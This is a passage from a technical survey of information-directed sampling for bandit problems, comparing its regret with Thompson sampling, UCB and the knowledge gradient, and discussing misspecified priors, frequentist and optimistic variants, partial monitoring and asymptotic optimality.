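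One-step lookahead picks the experiment after which a Thompson draw is expected to have the least regret. When the program searched the whole range, lookahead and pure information gain led to better final designs than IDS, but their regret in the first three experiments was about seven times that of IDS. When the program chose only among Thompson draws, the three rules' final regret did not differ statistically significantly, and IDS had by far the lowest regret along the way.

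IDS also had less total regret than the greedy rule, despite having more in the first two experiments. When choosing among Thompson draws, IDS had regrets of 0.460, 0.384 and 0.035 in the first three experiments, compared with 0.369, 0.365 and 0.221 for the greedy rule. A greedy agent can get stuck repeating nearly the same experiment. Even choosing the first three designs at random led to a better final design than the greedy rule did, with a regret of 0.057.

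The second problem is to design a repressilator, a ring of three genes that suppress one another and can produce regular oscillations. The agent sets three reaction parameters to reach a target frequency, and the simulator includes random molecular noise. Over 100 simulated cases, the total regret was 0.833 for IDS, 0.854 for the greedy rule, 1.112 for Thompson sampling and 2.048 for information gain alone. IDS and the greedy rule differ by much less than the standard errors of about 0.075. Information gain alone had the lowest final regret, 0.051 compared with 0.090 for IDS, but this difference could also be due to chance, since the standard errors are about 0.02.

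Kobiela and Gutmann then allowed only one experiment before the final choice. Among Thompson draws, the mean final regret was 0.105 for information gain, 0.170 for the greedy rule and 0.177 for IDS, again with wide margins of error. If only the final design matters, regret in the first experiment is irrelevant, so IDS avoids some informative designs for no benefit.

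## How well does it perform in simulated bandits, and how close is it to optimal?

### Three standard problems

Russo and Van Roy compared IDS with other rules on three simulated problems, none of which has an action designed to be revealing. Thompson sampling and UCB were already very effective on such problems, so these simulations are a harder test for IDS than the earlier examples.

In the first problem, ten ads have unknown click rates, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent makes 1,000 choices. In the second, ten arms give normally distributed rewards. The arms' means and the noise in each reward both have a standard deviation of 1. The third is a linear bandit with 30 actions and five features. In every run, the true values came from the same prior that the Bayesian agents used, so the results don't show how well those agents perform with a wrong prior.

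The table gives the mean total regret, in most cases over 2,000 runs.

| Rule | Ten ads | Ten normal arms | Linear bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 18.0 | – | – |
| Variance-based IDS | 18.1 | 58.4 | 29.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 69.1 | 38.0 |
| Bayes-UCB | 22.8 | 63.8 | 32.9 |
| UCB with bounds designed for proofs | 130.7 | 157.6 | 58.7 |
| UCB with bounds adjusted for performance | 36.3 | 53.8 | 29.1 |
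| Knowledge gradient | 51.0 | 65.5 | 33.2 |
| KG* | 18.4 | 50.3 | 30.0 |

Compared with Thompson sampling, IDS or its variance-based version had 36% less regret with the ads, 15% less with the normal arms and 23% less in the linear problem. The theoretical bound on regret with the ads is 107 for both rules, and both had far less regret than that.

With the normal arms, KG* and the adjusted UCB rule both had lower regret than IDS. KG*'s regret was lower by about 8, well beyond the standard errors of about 2, while the UCB rule's was lower by 4.6, only about twice the standard error of the difference. Both rules had advantages that IDS lacked. The knowledge gradient and KG* receive the number of rounds in advance and explore less near the end. For the UCB rule, Russo and Van Roy tried many sizes of exploration bonus on the same problem and kept the best one. With the ads, the difference between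 IDS and KG* is too small to be meaningful.

In the ad problem, the UCB version designed for proofs is UCB1, which adds √(2 ln t/n) to the average reward of an arm played n times by round t. After 1,000 rounds, an arm with 50 plays still gets a bonus of 0.53, although the standard error of its estimated click rate is at most 0.07. The agent therefore keeps playing arms that are clearly worse.

Russo and Van Roy also ran a longer test with three ads whose click rates they fixed at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Over 10,000 rounds, the regret of IDS appeared to grow at the slowest rate that theory allows in the long run, but they could run the test only 200 times.

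### Rare but costly runs

Regret varies widely between runs, which the means don't show. The next table gives the median regret and the 95th percentile, which one run in twenty exceeds. The IDS row uses the ordinary version for the ads problem and the variance-based version for the other two.

| Rule | Ads: median | Ads: 95th | Normal: median | Normal: 95th | Linear: median | Linear: 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
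| IDS | 13.3 | 51.9 | 39.2 | 158.1 | 23.2 | 67.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 25.3 | 53.9 | 61.8 | 126.5 | 34.3 | 67.5 |
| Bayes-UCB | 20.1 | 47.0 | 57.5 | 116.7 | 29.2 | 58.4 |
| Knowledge gradient | 11.9 | 204.2 | 25.9 | 283.9 | 24.1 | 94.5 |
| KG* | 8.7 | 76.6 | 29.9 | 155.6 | 20.6 | 96.1 |

With the normal arms, IDS had a much lower median regret than Thompson sampling. At the 90th percentile, both had regrets of about 105, and beyond that IDS had higher regret. Bayes-UCB had the lowest 95th percentile regret of these five rules in all three problems.

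The knowledge gradient shows a more extreme version of the same pattern. With the ads, its regret was below 0.7 in the best tenth of runs, where it found the best ad almost at once, and above 159 in the worst tenth. Russo and Van Roy attribute this to too little exploration. The bad runs of IDS probably have a similar cause. If the best arm gives a few poor rewards early, an agent that explores little may take a long time to return to it. Spending 1,000 rounds on an arm whose mean is 0.2 below the best arm's adds 200 to regret.

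IDS minimises a ratio of averages, which does not account for this spread. A designer who mainly wants to avoid very bad runs might therefore prefer Bayes-UCB for problems like these, despite its higher average regret.

### Actions with shared causes

*Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* reports simulations where the actions share causes. Suppose a hospital can treat every patient, treat none, or leave the decision to its doctors. A patient's age affects both the doctors' decision and the chance of recovery. If the doctors decide, the results from the patients they treat show how well the treatment works at each age, which also improves the estimate for treating everyone.

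The shared causes also affect the prior. If the agent treats all values of the unknown probabilities as equally likely, leaving the decision to the doctors has about an 8% chance of being the best action, and the other two actions have about 46% each. At any age, the recovery rate under the doctors' decisions lies between the rates with and without treatment, so their decisions can be best only if different ages need different treatment and the doctors tend to get this right. The unequal chances lower the entropy of A* from 1.10 nats, the value for three equally likely actions, to about 0.92, and lower the regret bound over 2,000 rounds from 57.4 to 52.4.

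The simulations cover a problem with three actions, run for 2,000 rounds, and problems with four and nine actions, each run for 5,000. In the two larger problems, the agent sees a context with three possible values before each choice, and the best action depends on it. Over 500 runs of each problem, IDS had lower average regret than a version of Thompson sampling that used the same causal model. Both did better than an earlier causal method and than ordinary UCB and Thompson sampling, which treated the actions as unrelated.

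Only the comparison between IDS and causal Thompson sampling isolates the effect of the rule for choosing actions, because the ordinary methods also lack the causal model. Each problem has one fixed set of true probabilities, so the 500 runs average out luck in the outcomes but do not show how the rules would compare with different probabilities and the same causal structure.

In each round, the IDS agent estimated regret and information gain from 1,000 posterior draws. The paper proves a regret bound that allows for errors in these estimates, but the bound is not informative with so few draws. At a 99% confidence level, the guaranteed margin of error for the information gain is 1.39 nats with three actions and 3.82 with nine, both larger than the 0.69 nats of information that a yes-or-no reward can carry at most. The simulated agent used the estimates without adjusting for these margins.

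### When the number of rounds is known

Because IDS ignores the number of rounds left, the agent explores in the last round as readily as in the first. The earlier problem with one known and one unknown arm shows how this can hurt performance. Suppose the unknown arm has a 1/4 chance of being the better one. Working backwards from the last round shows that the Bayes-optimal agent tries it only if at least seven rounds remain, because with fewer rounds the expected gain from what it learns is too small to make up for the expected loss from trying. An IDS agent with the same beliefs tries the unknown arm half the time, even in the last round.

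If only two rounds remain, the expected total regret is 0.125 for the optimal agent and 0.227 for the IDS agent. Over a long run, a few wasted trials at the end matter much less.

Russo and Van Roy compared variance-based IDS with the knowledge gradient algorithm over runs of different lengths. They gave the knowledge gradient algorithm the length of each run.

| Rounds | Normal arms: IDS | Normal arms: knowledge gradient | Linear: IDS | Linear: knowledge gradient |
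|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| 50 | 21.1 | 20.5 | 19.6 | 19.0 |
| 100 | 27.3 | 25.4 | 23.3 | 24.1 |
| 250 | 36.7 | 35.2 | 31.1 | 34.4 |
| 500 | 48.2 | 45.3 | 34.7 | 43.0 |
| 1,000 | 58.3 | 62.9 | – | – |
| 2,000 | 68.4 | 80.0 | – | – |

IDS's regret was never more than 8% above the knowledge gradient's, and it was lower in the longest runs of both problems. This suggests that IDS's not knowing the horizon adds little to its regret in such problems, although the knowledge gradient only approximates the optimal policy. Russo and Van Roy believe that IDS could be modified to use a known horizon, but did not develop such a version.

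### Distance from the Bayes-optimal policy

None of these experiments includes the Bayes-optimal policy, because computing it for ten arms and 1,000 rounds is not feasible. Hirling and colleagues studied a much smaller problem that allows the comparison. The agent chooses between two coins, one of which is better. Each coin has its own number θ above 1/2, and it wins with probability θ if it is the better coin and 1 − θ if it is not. The agent knows both values of θ but not which coin is better, so its entire belief is a single number p, the probability that coin 2 is better.

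With a discount factor of γ, the problem effectively lasts about 1/(1 − γ) rounds. This is 100 rounds for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. The optimal value of a belief satisfies the Bellman equation:

value(p) = max over coins of [expected reward + γ × expected value of the next p].

To solve it, a computer starts with a guess for the value at every p and repeatedly puts the current guess into the right-hand side to get the next one. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the optimal value.

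The usual regret bound for IDS does not carry over to discounted rewards, which is why Hirling and colleagues add part of the current entropy to the mutual information. Their measure is the same as

I = H(now) − γ × E[H(next)].

If round t has weight γᵗ, the second term in each round cancels the first term in the next, so the total is the initial entropy H whatever the agent does. For the squared ratio, this gives a bound of √(ΨH/(1 − γ)), where Ψ is the largest ratio at any belief. This bound has the same form as the central bound, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of the number of rounds.

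Their version of IDS also has a tuning parameter α. The agent minimises

Δ^(1/(1 − α)) / I,

which is the squared ratio at α = 1/2 and the plain ratio at α = 0. As α approaches 1, the agent becomes greedy.

When the two coins have the same θ, IDS is exactly optimal for every α. A loss with one coin is then as informative as a win with the other, so both coins have the same information gain. The agent therefore only has to minimise regret, and the greedy policy is optimal. This case confirms that IDS stops exploring when exploration has no benefit, but it does not test the trade-off between regret and information.

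Regret also stays bounded in this case. If the agent starts at p = 1/2, its total regret approaches 1/(2δ) as γ approaches 1, where δ = 2θ − 1 is the difference between the coins' chances of winning. For θ = 0.55, the limit is 5. Each wrong choice loses 0.1, so the agent makes an average of 50 wrong choices in total.

IDS has to make a trade-off when coin 1 is fair and only coin 2 gives the agent information. Hirling and colleagues found that in this case, the optimal regret and the regret of IDS with α = 0 both grow with the logarithm of the effective horizon. The plain and squared versions of IDS both explore too little.

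When θ = 0.55 for coin 2 and γ = 0.99, the optimal agent keeps playing coin 2 until p falls to a little over 0.2. With α = 0, the IDS agent stops playing coin 2 at about 0.37. With α = 1/2, it never plays coin 2 when p is below about 0.42. From a starting belief of p = 0.4, the discounted regret is 1.43 for the optimal agent, 1.73 for α = 0 and 2.00 for α = 1/2.

This greediness comes from the added entropy term. The earlier formula for a known standard implies that ordinary IDS would always play coin 2 at p = 0.4, as the optimal agent does. At p = 0.1, it would still play coin 2 one time in eight, whereas the optimal agent with γ = 0.99 would have stopped well before p fell that low.

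When both coins are biased but have different values of θ, the squared version becomes steadily worse as the difference between the two biases grows. The plain version is nearly optimal for some combinations, too greedy for others and too exploratory for the rest. The squared version is better when one coin's θ is close to 1 and the other's is between 0.6 and 0.7.

The best α can also change with the horizon. When Hirling and colleagues raised γ to 0.999, the plain version sometimes explored too much, and a higher α worked better. Their explanation is that IDS uses a one-step ratio while the optimal policy accounts for all future rounds, so the two respond differently to a change in γ. They found no formula for the best α.

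### What a one-step rule can miss

The most serious objection to IDS is that it counts only the information in the next observation. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* raises it against the version that seeks only information, using the earlier example of an arm that becomes informative only after two pulls.

The objection does not undermine IDS's guarantee in an ordinary bandit. With K arms, the information ratio is at most K/2 in every round, so an agent with ten arms can have an expected regret of 0.1 in a round only if it also expects to gain at least 0.1²/5 = 0.002 nats of information about which arm is best. It can gain at most 2.30 nats in total, so on average its expected regret can be 0.1 or more in at most about 1,150 rounds, however long it runs. It may still learn more slowly than an agent that plans ahead.

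The rule that seeks only information has a similar guarantee in ordinary bandits. Russo and Van Roy consider an agent that experiments for T rounds and is then judged only on its final choice. In each round, the squared expected regret of the greedy action is at most that of IDS, which is at most K/2 times the information gain of IDS. The information-seeking agent gains at least as much as IDS would from the same posterior. By the same argument as for the central bound, the greedy action's expected regret, averaged over the T rounds, is at most

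√(K H(A*) / (2T)).

More data cannot raise this expected regret on average, so the same bound applies to the final choice. For ten arms that are equally likely to be the best and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 0.107.

A one-step rule can still incur avoidable regret if the agent sees a context before each choice. *Contextual Information-Directed Sampling* (2022) gives an example with two equally common contexts. The only action that reveals what to do in context 1 is available in context 2, where it has a regret of 1. An agent that minimises the ratio for the current context alone never takes this action, because the information is useless in context 2. It would do better to accept that regret once and use the information whenever context 1 returns.

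In the second example, the agent explores too much. It can get the information it needs for context 2 without regret in context 1, but in context 2 it may still take a high-regret action to get the same information immediately. Minimising a single ratio averaged over both contexts solves both problems, provided the agent knows how often each context occurs. The paper notes that UCB and Thompson sampling can have similar shortcomings, since neither accounts for how often each context occurs.

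The objection does apply to the regret-minimising rule when an action changes what later actions can do. The guarantee requires that, in any given world, an action's outcomes have the same distribution in every round. Suppose a safe arm always pays 1/2, while a second arm breaks this requirement by paying nothing on its first two pulls and then either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. The first pull of the second arm gives up 1/2 and reveals nothing, so an IDS agent plays the safe arm forever. If the second arm is the good kind, the agent loses 1/2 in almost every round. An agent that planned three pulls ahead would learn which kind it was by the third pull, giving up at most 1.5 in total to find out.

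## Does the rule need a correct prior?

The regret bounds for the original rule apply to regret averaged over the agent's prior, so they give little protection in a world with low prior probability. A designer may have no good reason to trust the prior.

### What a wrong prior costs

In the earlier problem, arm 1 wins half the time and arm 2 wins with probability 3/4 or 1/4. Suppose the true probability for arm 2 is 3/4, but the agent's prior gives this a probability of only 0.001. An IDS agent then plays arm 2 with probability about 0.001, so it takes about 1,000 rounds on average to try arm 2 for the first time. By then it has won about 250 fewer times than if it had always played arm 2. If the first try is a loss, which happens a quarter of the time, the next try takes about 3,000 more rounds on average. If the prior probability were zero, the agent would never try arm 2.

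The opposite mistake causes little regret. If arm 2 is bad and the agent is 99.9% sure that it is good, the agent plays it and sees mostly losses. Once losses outnumber wins by seven, the agent starts going back to arm 1. This takes 14 rounds on average and adds 3.5 to the regret.

The first mistake lasts because it stops the agent from collecting the data that would correct it. If the agent saw arm 2's outcome in every round, whichever arm it played, it would correct that mistake in about 14 rounds too. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) draws the same contrast with passive learning, where the effect of the prior usually fades as data accumulate.

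Most results on wrong priors concern Thompson sampling, which behaves almost exactly like IDS in this example. In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) showed that, in a special case, Thompson sampling's worst-case regret is of order √(T/p) for a poor prior and √((1 − p)T) for a good one, where p is the prior probability of the true world. They also proved matching lower bounds. Reducing p from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore multiplies the worst-case regret by about ten.

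*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) compares Thompson sampling under a wrong prior with Thompson sampling under the right one. Over H rounds, the expected total rewards differ by at most

2H² · TV · B,

where B is the largest possible difference between the arms' mean rewards, and TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. If TV is 0.001 and B is 1, the limit is 20 over 100 rounds. Over 1,000 rounds it is 2,000, which is no use because the difference cannot exceed 1,000.

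The Bayesian bound on IDS implies a weak bound on the regret in each world. Regret is never negative, so the regret in a world with prior probability p is at most 1/p times the Bayesian regret. In the two-arm problem with p = 1/4, the earlier bound of 506 over a million rounds becomes 2,024 for the world where arm 2 is good. With p = 0.001, the bound for that world is about 60,000. With a continuous prior, each world has probability zero and the argument gives no bound.

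A frequentist guarantee holds for every fixed world in a class, usually with high probability over the noise. The designer must still assume, for instance, that mean rewards are linear in known features and that the noise stays below a known level, but does not have to decide which worlds in the class are likely.

### Confidence sets in place of a posterior

Johannes Kirschner and Andreas Krause developed a frequentist form of IDS in *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise*. Without a posterior, the agent cannot average regret over possible worlds. Instead, it fits the unknown weights by least squares and computes a confidence interval for the mean reward of each action. It then assumes the worst about the action it is considering and the best about its rivals:

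Δ⁺(a) = (highest upper limit of any action) − (lower limit of a).

As long as all the intervals contain the true means, Δ⁺(a) is at least as large as the true regret.

For example, suppose the estimated mean is 0.6 ± 0.05 for action 1 and 0.5 ± 0.2 for action 2. The highest upper limit is 0.7, so the regret estimates are 0.15 for action 1 and 0.4 for action 2.

For information gain, the agent can use

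I(a) = ln(1 + σ(a)²/ρ(a)²),

where σ(a) is the standard error of the estimated mean and ρ(a) is the standard deviation of the noise in one observation. This is the increase in the logarithm of a determinant, that of the matrix V, which records how precisely the agent has measured the weights in each direction. The more the determinant grows, the smaller the region of weights that still fit the data. If the weights did come from a normal prior, I(a) would be twice the mutual information between the weights and the observation. The guarantee does not require this. It uses I(a) only as a measure of progress.

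If each interval in the example extends two standard errors on either side of the estimate, the standard errors are 0.025 and 0.1. With a noise level of 0.5 for both actions, the information gains are 0.0025 and 0.039. The earlier formula for mixing two actions then gives action 2 a probability of 0.46.

The proof of the regret bound follows the Bayesian one, but a bound on the total gain replaces the entropy of A*. With d features and n rounds, the total gain is at most about d ln(1 + n/d), whichever actions the agent takes. For five features and 10,000 rounds, that is 38. The ratio is also bounded, because IDS achieves a ratio no higher than that of the action UCB would choose. That action has the highest upper limit, so its Δ⁺ is the full width of its interval, or 2βσ if the interval extends β standard errors each way. Its gain is at least σ²/(2ρ²) once gains are below 1, so its ratio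 is at most 8β²ρ². Together, the two bounds give regret of order d√n, up to logarithms, for any true weights of bounded size.

Much of the guarantee's drawback comes from how large β can become. In this example with five features, the standard formula lets β reach 7.6 so that, with 95% probability, the intervals hold in every round. The agent may therefore act as if its estimates were much less certain than they are.

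### When some actions are noisier than others

Kirschner and Krause designed this version for problems where the noise depends on the action. Suppose a laboratory is looking for the best of several compounds and can measure each with either of two instruments. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 with the accurate instrument and 2 with the rough one. The reward is the compound's true yield, so the choice of instrument does not affect it.

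A UCB agent uses only the upper limit for each compound's yield, and a Thompson sampling agent draws a plausible yield for each compound. Neither the limit nor the draw depends on which instrument the agent uses next, so neither agent has a reason to prefer the accurate one. Measuring one compound to a standard error of 0.1 takes 25 accurate measurements or 400 rough ones. An agent that picks an instrument at random needs about 47, even if it gives the accurate results more weight.

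Under IDS, the two instruments have the same Δ⁺ but different gains. When the standard error is 0.5, the gain is 0.69 for the accurate instrument and 0.06 for the rough one, so the agent always uses the accurate one.

Noise also affects the choice between actions with different rewards. In the example with estimates of 0.6 and 0.5, raising the noise of action 2 from 0.5 to 2 lowers its gain to 0.0025, the same as for action 1. The IDS agent then plays only action 1 until further plays have reduced that action's gain. A UCB agent with the same intervals plays action 2 at either noise level. (Deep reinforcement learning also has noise that varies between actions, and a later section describes how agents there estimate it.)

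Kirschner and Krause simulated linear problems with three features and 30 random actions, with 500 runs each. When all actions had the same noise level, one version of IDS had almost the same regret as UCB. When each action had its own noise level between 0.1 and 1, that version had less regret than UCB, even when UCB used an estimator that puts less weight on noisy data.

That version counts only information about the action that UCB would choose, instead of using the formula for I(a) above. The version that counts information about all the weights explored too much when the noise was equal across actions, probably because it kept learning about actions that were far from the best. Removing the prior therefore does not solve the earlier problem of irrelevant information. The paper also warns that a designer could make information-directed rules look worse by giving a poor action very little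 noise, or better by giving the best action very little.

### When the agent does not see its reward

In a bandit problem, the agent observes the reward of the action it takes. *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* drops this assumption. The reward is still a weighted sum of the action's features, but the agent instead sees a noisy value of another linear function of the same weights. This function can differ between actions.

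Suppose a factory can sell each batch as premium or standard, but sees no sales figures showing which label earns more. It can open a batch for testing, which costs 1 and gives a noisy measurement of the difference in earnings. Testing is never the best action, so Thompson sampling and UCB agents never test, and their regret can grow in proportion to time.

An agent that does test faces a trade-off. If one label is better by ε and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the agent needs about 1/ε² tests to find out which. Otherwise, it may lose ε per round, or εn over n rounds. The regret from testing equals the regret from not finding out when ε = n^(−1/3), and both are then n^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the regret is about 10,000.

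In an ordinary bandit, each trial of the worse arm adds only ε to the regret, so finding the better arm results in a regret of about 1/ε. This equals εn, the regret from playing the worse arm in all n rounds, when ε = 1/√n. Over a million rounds, the regret is then about 1,000.

The paper proves that every linear game with finitely many actions falls into one of four classes, given here without logarithmic factors.

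| How the agent can learn which action is better | Worst-case regret over n rounds |
|---|---|
| It has no need to, because only one action can ever be the best | 0 |
| From actions that could themselves be the best | √n |
| Only with the help of actions that could not be the best | n^(2/3) |
| It cannot, for at least one pair of actions | n |

A problem in which the agent chooses two options and sees only which did better can fall into either of the middle classes. Regret grows like √n if the agent can compare any pair, and like n^(2/3) if it can compare only neighbouring options.

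IDS achieves the best rate in every class without the designer having to identify the problem's class. In the n^(2/3) class, let δ be the estimated regret of the greedy action. The paper shows that some other action has a gain of at least δ²/c, where c depends on the game and, only logarithmically, on the number of rounds. That action's regret is at most 1. If the agent takes it with probability δ and the greedy action otherwise, its expected regret is at most 2δ and its gain is at least δ³/c. The ratio of cubed regret to gain is therefore at most 8c. The regret of IDS then grows like n^(2/3), by the earlier results on ratios with other exponents.

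The four classes do not cover continuous actions. If the factory could adjust a setting smoothly around a rounded optimum, an error of ε in its estimate would add only about ε² of regret per round. The regret from testing, about 1/ε², would equal the regret from that error over n rounds, ε²n, when ε = n^(−1/4). Total regret would then be on the order of √n. The paper proves that IDS achieves this rate when the set of actions is curved everywhere, like a ball.

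### The best possible long-run rate

The rates so far describe the worst world in a class. In a fixed world with clear differences between the arms, regret can grow much more slowly, like the logarithm of time. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, trace the exact limit to a 1985 paper by Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins. It applies to every consistent rule, meaning one whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T in every world. For independent arms, the regret of such a rule divided by ln T is in the long run at least

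Σ Δ(a) / D(a ‖ best), summed over the suboptimal arms.

Here, Δ(a) is the true regret of arm a and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reward distribution of arm a to that of the best arm.

The direction of the divergence matters because the evidence about arm a comes from playing arm a. To safely stop playing arm a, the agent must rule out that this arm is as good as the best one. Each play yields D(a ‖ best) nats of evidence on average, and the agent needs about ln T nats, so it must play arm a about ln T/D(a ‖ best) times. *Sharp Deviations Bounds for Dirichlet Weighted Sums* (2023) gives a more general form for when the agent knows less about the reward distributions. It uses the smallest divergence from arm a's distribution to any allowed distribution with a mean at least as high as the best arm's.

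For the three ads in Russo and Van Roy's long simulation, with click rates of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the calculation is:

| Ad | Regret per showing | Divergence to the best ad | Showings needed by round 10,000 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0257 | 358 | 35.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1163 | 79 | 15.8 |

The sum is 5.61 ln T, or 51.6 at round 10,000. Russo and Van Roy write the divergence in the opposite direction, from the best arm to the suboptimal one, which would give 4.85 ln T, or 44.7. The limit applies to long-run growth, so a rule can have less regret than this at round 10,000 without contradicting it. IDS's regret appears to grow at the optimal rate in that simulation, but this does not prove that it does.

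Other rules do have such a proof. *Thompson Sampling* (2012) showed that Thompson sampling attains the Lai–Robbins limit for binary rewards (click or no click), settling a question open since 1933. Ren and Zhang proved bounds with the same leading constant for a UCB rule that Lai proposed.

### An asymptotically optimal version

In linear bandits, the agent can gather evidence about one action by playing another, so the limit becomes c* ln n, where c* is the lowest regret at which the agent can collect one nat of evidence against every world where some other action is best. In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, collecting one nat of evidence that A is better than B incurs 200 units of regret if the agent plays B but only 8 if it plays C.

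In *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling*, Kirschner and colleagues based a measure of information gain on this limit. For each rival to the apparent best action, the agent finds the weights closest to its current estimate that would make the rival at least as good. An action's gain measures how well playing it would distinguish the current estimate from these alternatives, with the most emphasis on those hardest to rule out. The agent adds an allowance for errors in its estimates. When the data rule out all the alternatives with enough confidence, the agent plays the apparent best action and ignores the outcome. Otherwise it follows IDS.

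The constant c* comes out of the ratio in a few steps. Late in a run, the apparent best action has a small estimated regret δ and yields almost no information. IDS mixes it with the cheapest source of evidence. By the formula for a known standard, the mixture has an estimated regret of 2δ and a ratio of 4δc*. Half of the 2δ only reflects uncertainty about how good the best action is, so the real regret is δ per round. The total gain is about ln n, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

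(2Σδ)² ≤ 4c* Σδ · ln n.

Dividing by 4Σδ leaves Σδ ≤ c* ln n, which is the lower limit.

Kirschner and colleagues proved three regret bounds for this algorithm. In the worst case, its regret is of order d√n ln n. In a fixed world where the second-best action is worse than the best by Δ_min, its regret is of order d³(ln n)²/Δ_min. In the long run, its regret is c* ln n, which is the best possible. The last bound also has terms that can be exponentially large in quantities such as 1/Δ_min, so it may be informative only over very long runs.

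In a test on the example with A, B and C, with a noise variance of 0.1, the algorithm's regret reached the optimal rate of growth at around round 100,000 and was much lower than UCB's over a million rounds. On random problems with six actions and two features, the version with the smaller allowance for errors did about as well as UCB. The theory assumes that the best action is unique and that its features are not all zero.

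### What remains unproved for the Bayesian rule

These guarantees apply to modified rules. In 2018, Kirschner and Krause knew of no frequentist guarantee for the original Bayesian rule. No one has yet proved that this rule attains the Lai–Robbins limit, even for independent arms with binary rewards.

Hirling and colleagues found bounded or logarithmic regret, but only for their discounted version and for two coins with known biases. Kirschner and colleagues showed that, with normal beliefs, the weights in one version of their information gain approximate the posterior probabilities that the other actions are best. Their gain is therefore close to the Bayesian one late in a run, which makes a similar result for the original rule plausible.

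Nearly all the frequentist versions require rewards and observations to be linear in the unknown weights. In their later work on partial monitoring, Kirschner and colleagues list as open problems how to extend the method beyond linear models and how to define information gain when the noise is not normal.

### An optimistic posterior

Neu, Papini and Schwartz (2024), in *Optimistic Information-Directed Sampling*, avoid the need for linearity by keeping a posterior but changing how the agent updates it. In each round, the agent multiplies the weight of every possible world by

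(probability of the outcome in that world)^η × exp(λ × best mean reward in that world).

With η = 1 and λ = 0, this is Bayes' rule. The proofs use η = 1/4, which makes the agent react less strongly to each outcome, and a small λ, which gives extra weight to worlds where high rewards are possible.

In the two-arm problem, the best mean reward is 3/4 if arm 2 is good and 1/2 if it is bad. With λ = 0.01, the odds that arm 2 is good rise by 0.25% in every round, even while the agent plays only arm 1, when an ordinary posterior would not change. After 1,000 such rounds, the odds are 12 times as high.

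The agent then minimises the ratio of squared regret to information gain as usual, with both averaged over the optimistic posterior. It measures information with the squared Hellinger distance, ½Σ(√P − √Q)², instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Hellinger distance obeys the triangle inequality, which the proof uses to relate the gain the agent computes to what it learns about the true world.

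For losses between 0 and 1, the regret in any fixed world is at most

ln(1/p)/λ + λT(10Ψ̄ + 21/4),

where p is the prior probability of that world and Ψ̄ is the average ratio, which is at most 8K for K actions. The prior enters only through ln(1/p). Reducing p from 0.1 to 0.001 raises this bound at most threefold, whereas Liu and Li's worst case for Thompson sampling becomes ten times as bad. The prior still has to give the true world some probability, but it no longer has to be close to right.

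With N equally likely worlds and the best λ, the bound is √((320K + 21)T ln N), which grows at the best possible rate. But the constant is so large that with ten actions and ten possible worlds, the bound exceeds the number of rounds until about round 7,400. The method keeps the main advantage of IDS over Thompson sampling. In versions of Russo and Van Roy's examples, it plays the revealing action first and finds the special component by repeated halving.

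*Sparse Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* applies the idea to linear bandits with d features of which only s matter. It gives extra weight to worlds where the agent's past actions would have had high regret, rather than to all worlds with high possible rewards. Some worlds offer high rewards whatever the agent does, so they give it no reason to explore. The algorithm also lowers λ over time, so it does not need to know the number of rounds.

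Its regret is of order √(sdT) or (sT)^(2/3), whichever is smaller, up to logarithms. It is the first algorithm to achieve the best rates with both scarce and plentiful data in every fixed world. Bayesian IDS achieves them only on average over a prior. The designer must know s, and the second rate requires an optimal action that involves at most s features. The constants are again large. With 1,000 features, five of which matter, and the most favourable set of actions, the bound after a million rounds is about 3 million, more than the largest possible regret of 2 million.

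All these guarantees assume that the true mean rewards match one of the worlds the agent considers. Neu and colleagues allow for a wrong noise distribution but not wrong mean rewards. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes how Thompson sampling behaves when this assumption fails as still poorly understood.

### Adversaries and the decision-estimation coefficient

A stronger guarantee would hold even if an adversary chose every reward in advance, with regret measured against the best single action in hindsight. Bayesian bounds can lead to such guarantees through a minimax argument, which considers a game where a designer picks an algorithm and an opponent picks a prior over whole sequences of rewards. Under suitable conditions, the outcome is the same whoever moves first. So if a designer who sees the prior first can always keep Bayesian regret below a fixed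 number, then a single algorithm keeps regret below that number for every sequence.

The information-theoretic bound for K arms holds for every such prior. With ten arms and 1,000 rounds, some algorithm therefore has an expected regret of at most 107 against any adversary. The argument does not identify the algorithm, which may not be IDS with a convenient prior. *Mirror Descent and the Information Ratio* derives an explicit algorithm with bounds of this kind.

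In 2021, Dylan Foster, Sham Kakade, Jian Qian and Alexander Rakhlin proposed a related measure that does not use a prior at all, the decision-estimation coefficient. As Neu and colleagues describe it, the agent starts with a reference model, its current prediction of the outcomes. It then chooses the distribution over actions that minimises

max over worlds of [regret in that world − γ × squared Hellinger distance from the reference model],

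where γ is a positive number. A world can count heavily against a distribution only if the agent would have high regret there and would not notice that the outcomes differ from its predictions. Total regret is at most T times the coefficient, plus γ times the total error of the predictions. With K actions and N possible worlds, the coefficient is at most K/γ and the total error at most about ln N, so the best γ gives regret of order √(KT ln N). The coefficient also provides lower bounds on the regret of any algorithm, which the information ratio does not.

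The coefficient subtracts information from regret, while IDS divides by it, but the two forms are close. For any regret r, gain g and positive number μ,

r − μg ≤ r²/(4μg),

so a small ratio guarantees a small difference. The larger change is from an average over plausible worlds to a maximum over all of them. Neu and colleagues give an example where a single outcome identifies the best action beyond doubt. An agent that uses the coefficient may still hedge against worlds that this outcome has ruled out, while optimistic IDS drops them at once. In the example, however, this happens only if γ is smaller than the difference between the best action and the others, which is at most 1/2. The γ that gives the regret bound grows like √T and is far above that in a long run.

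## How does the rule change when actions have lasting effects?

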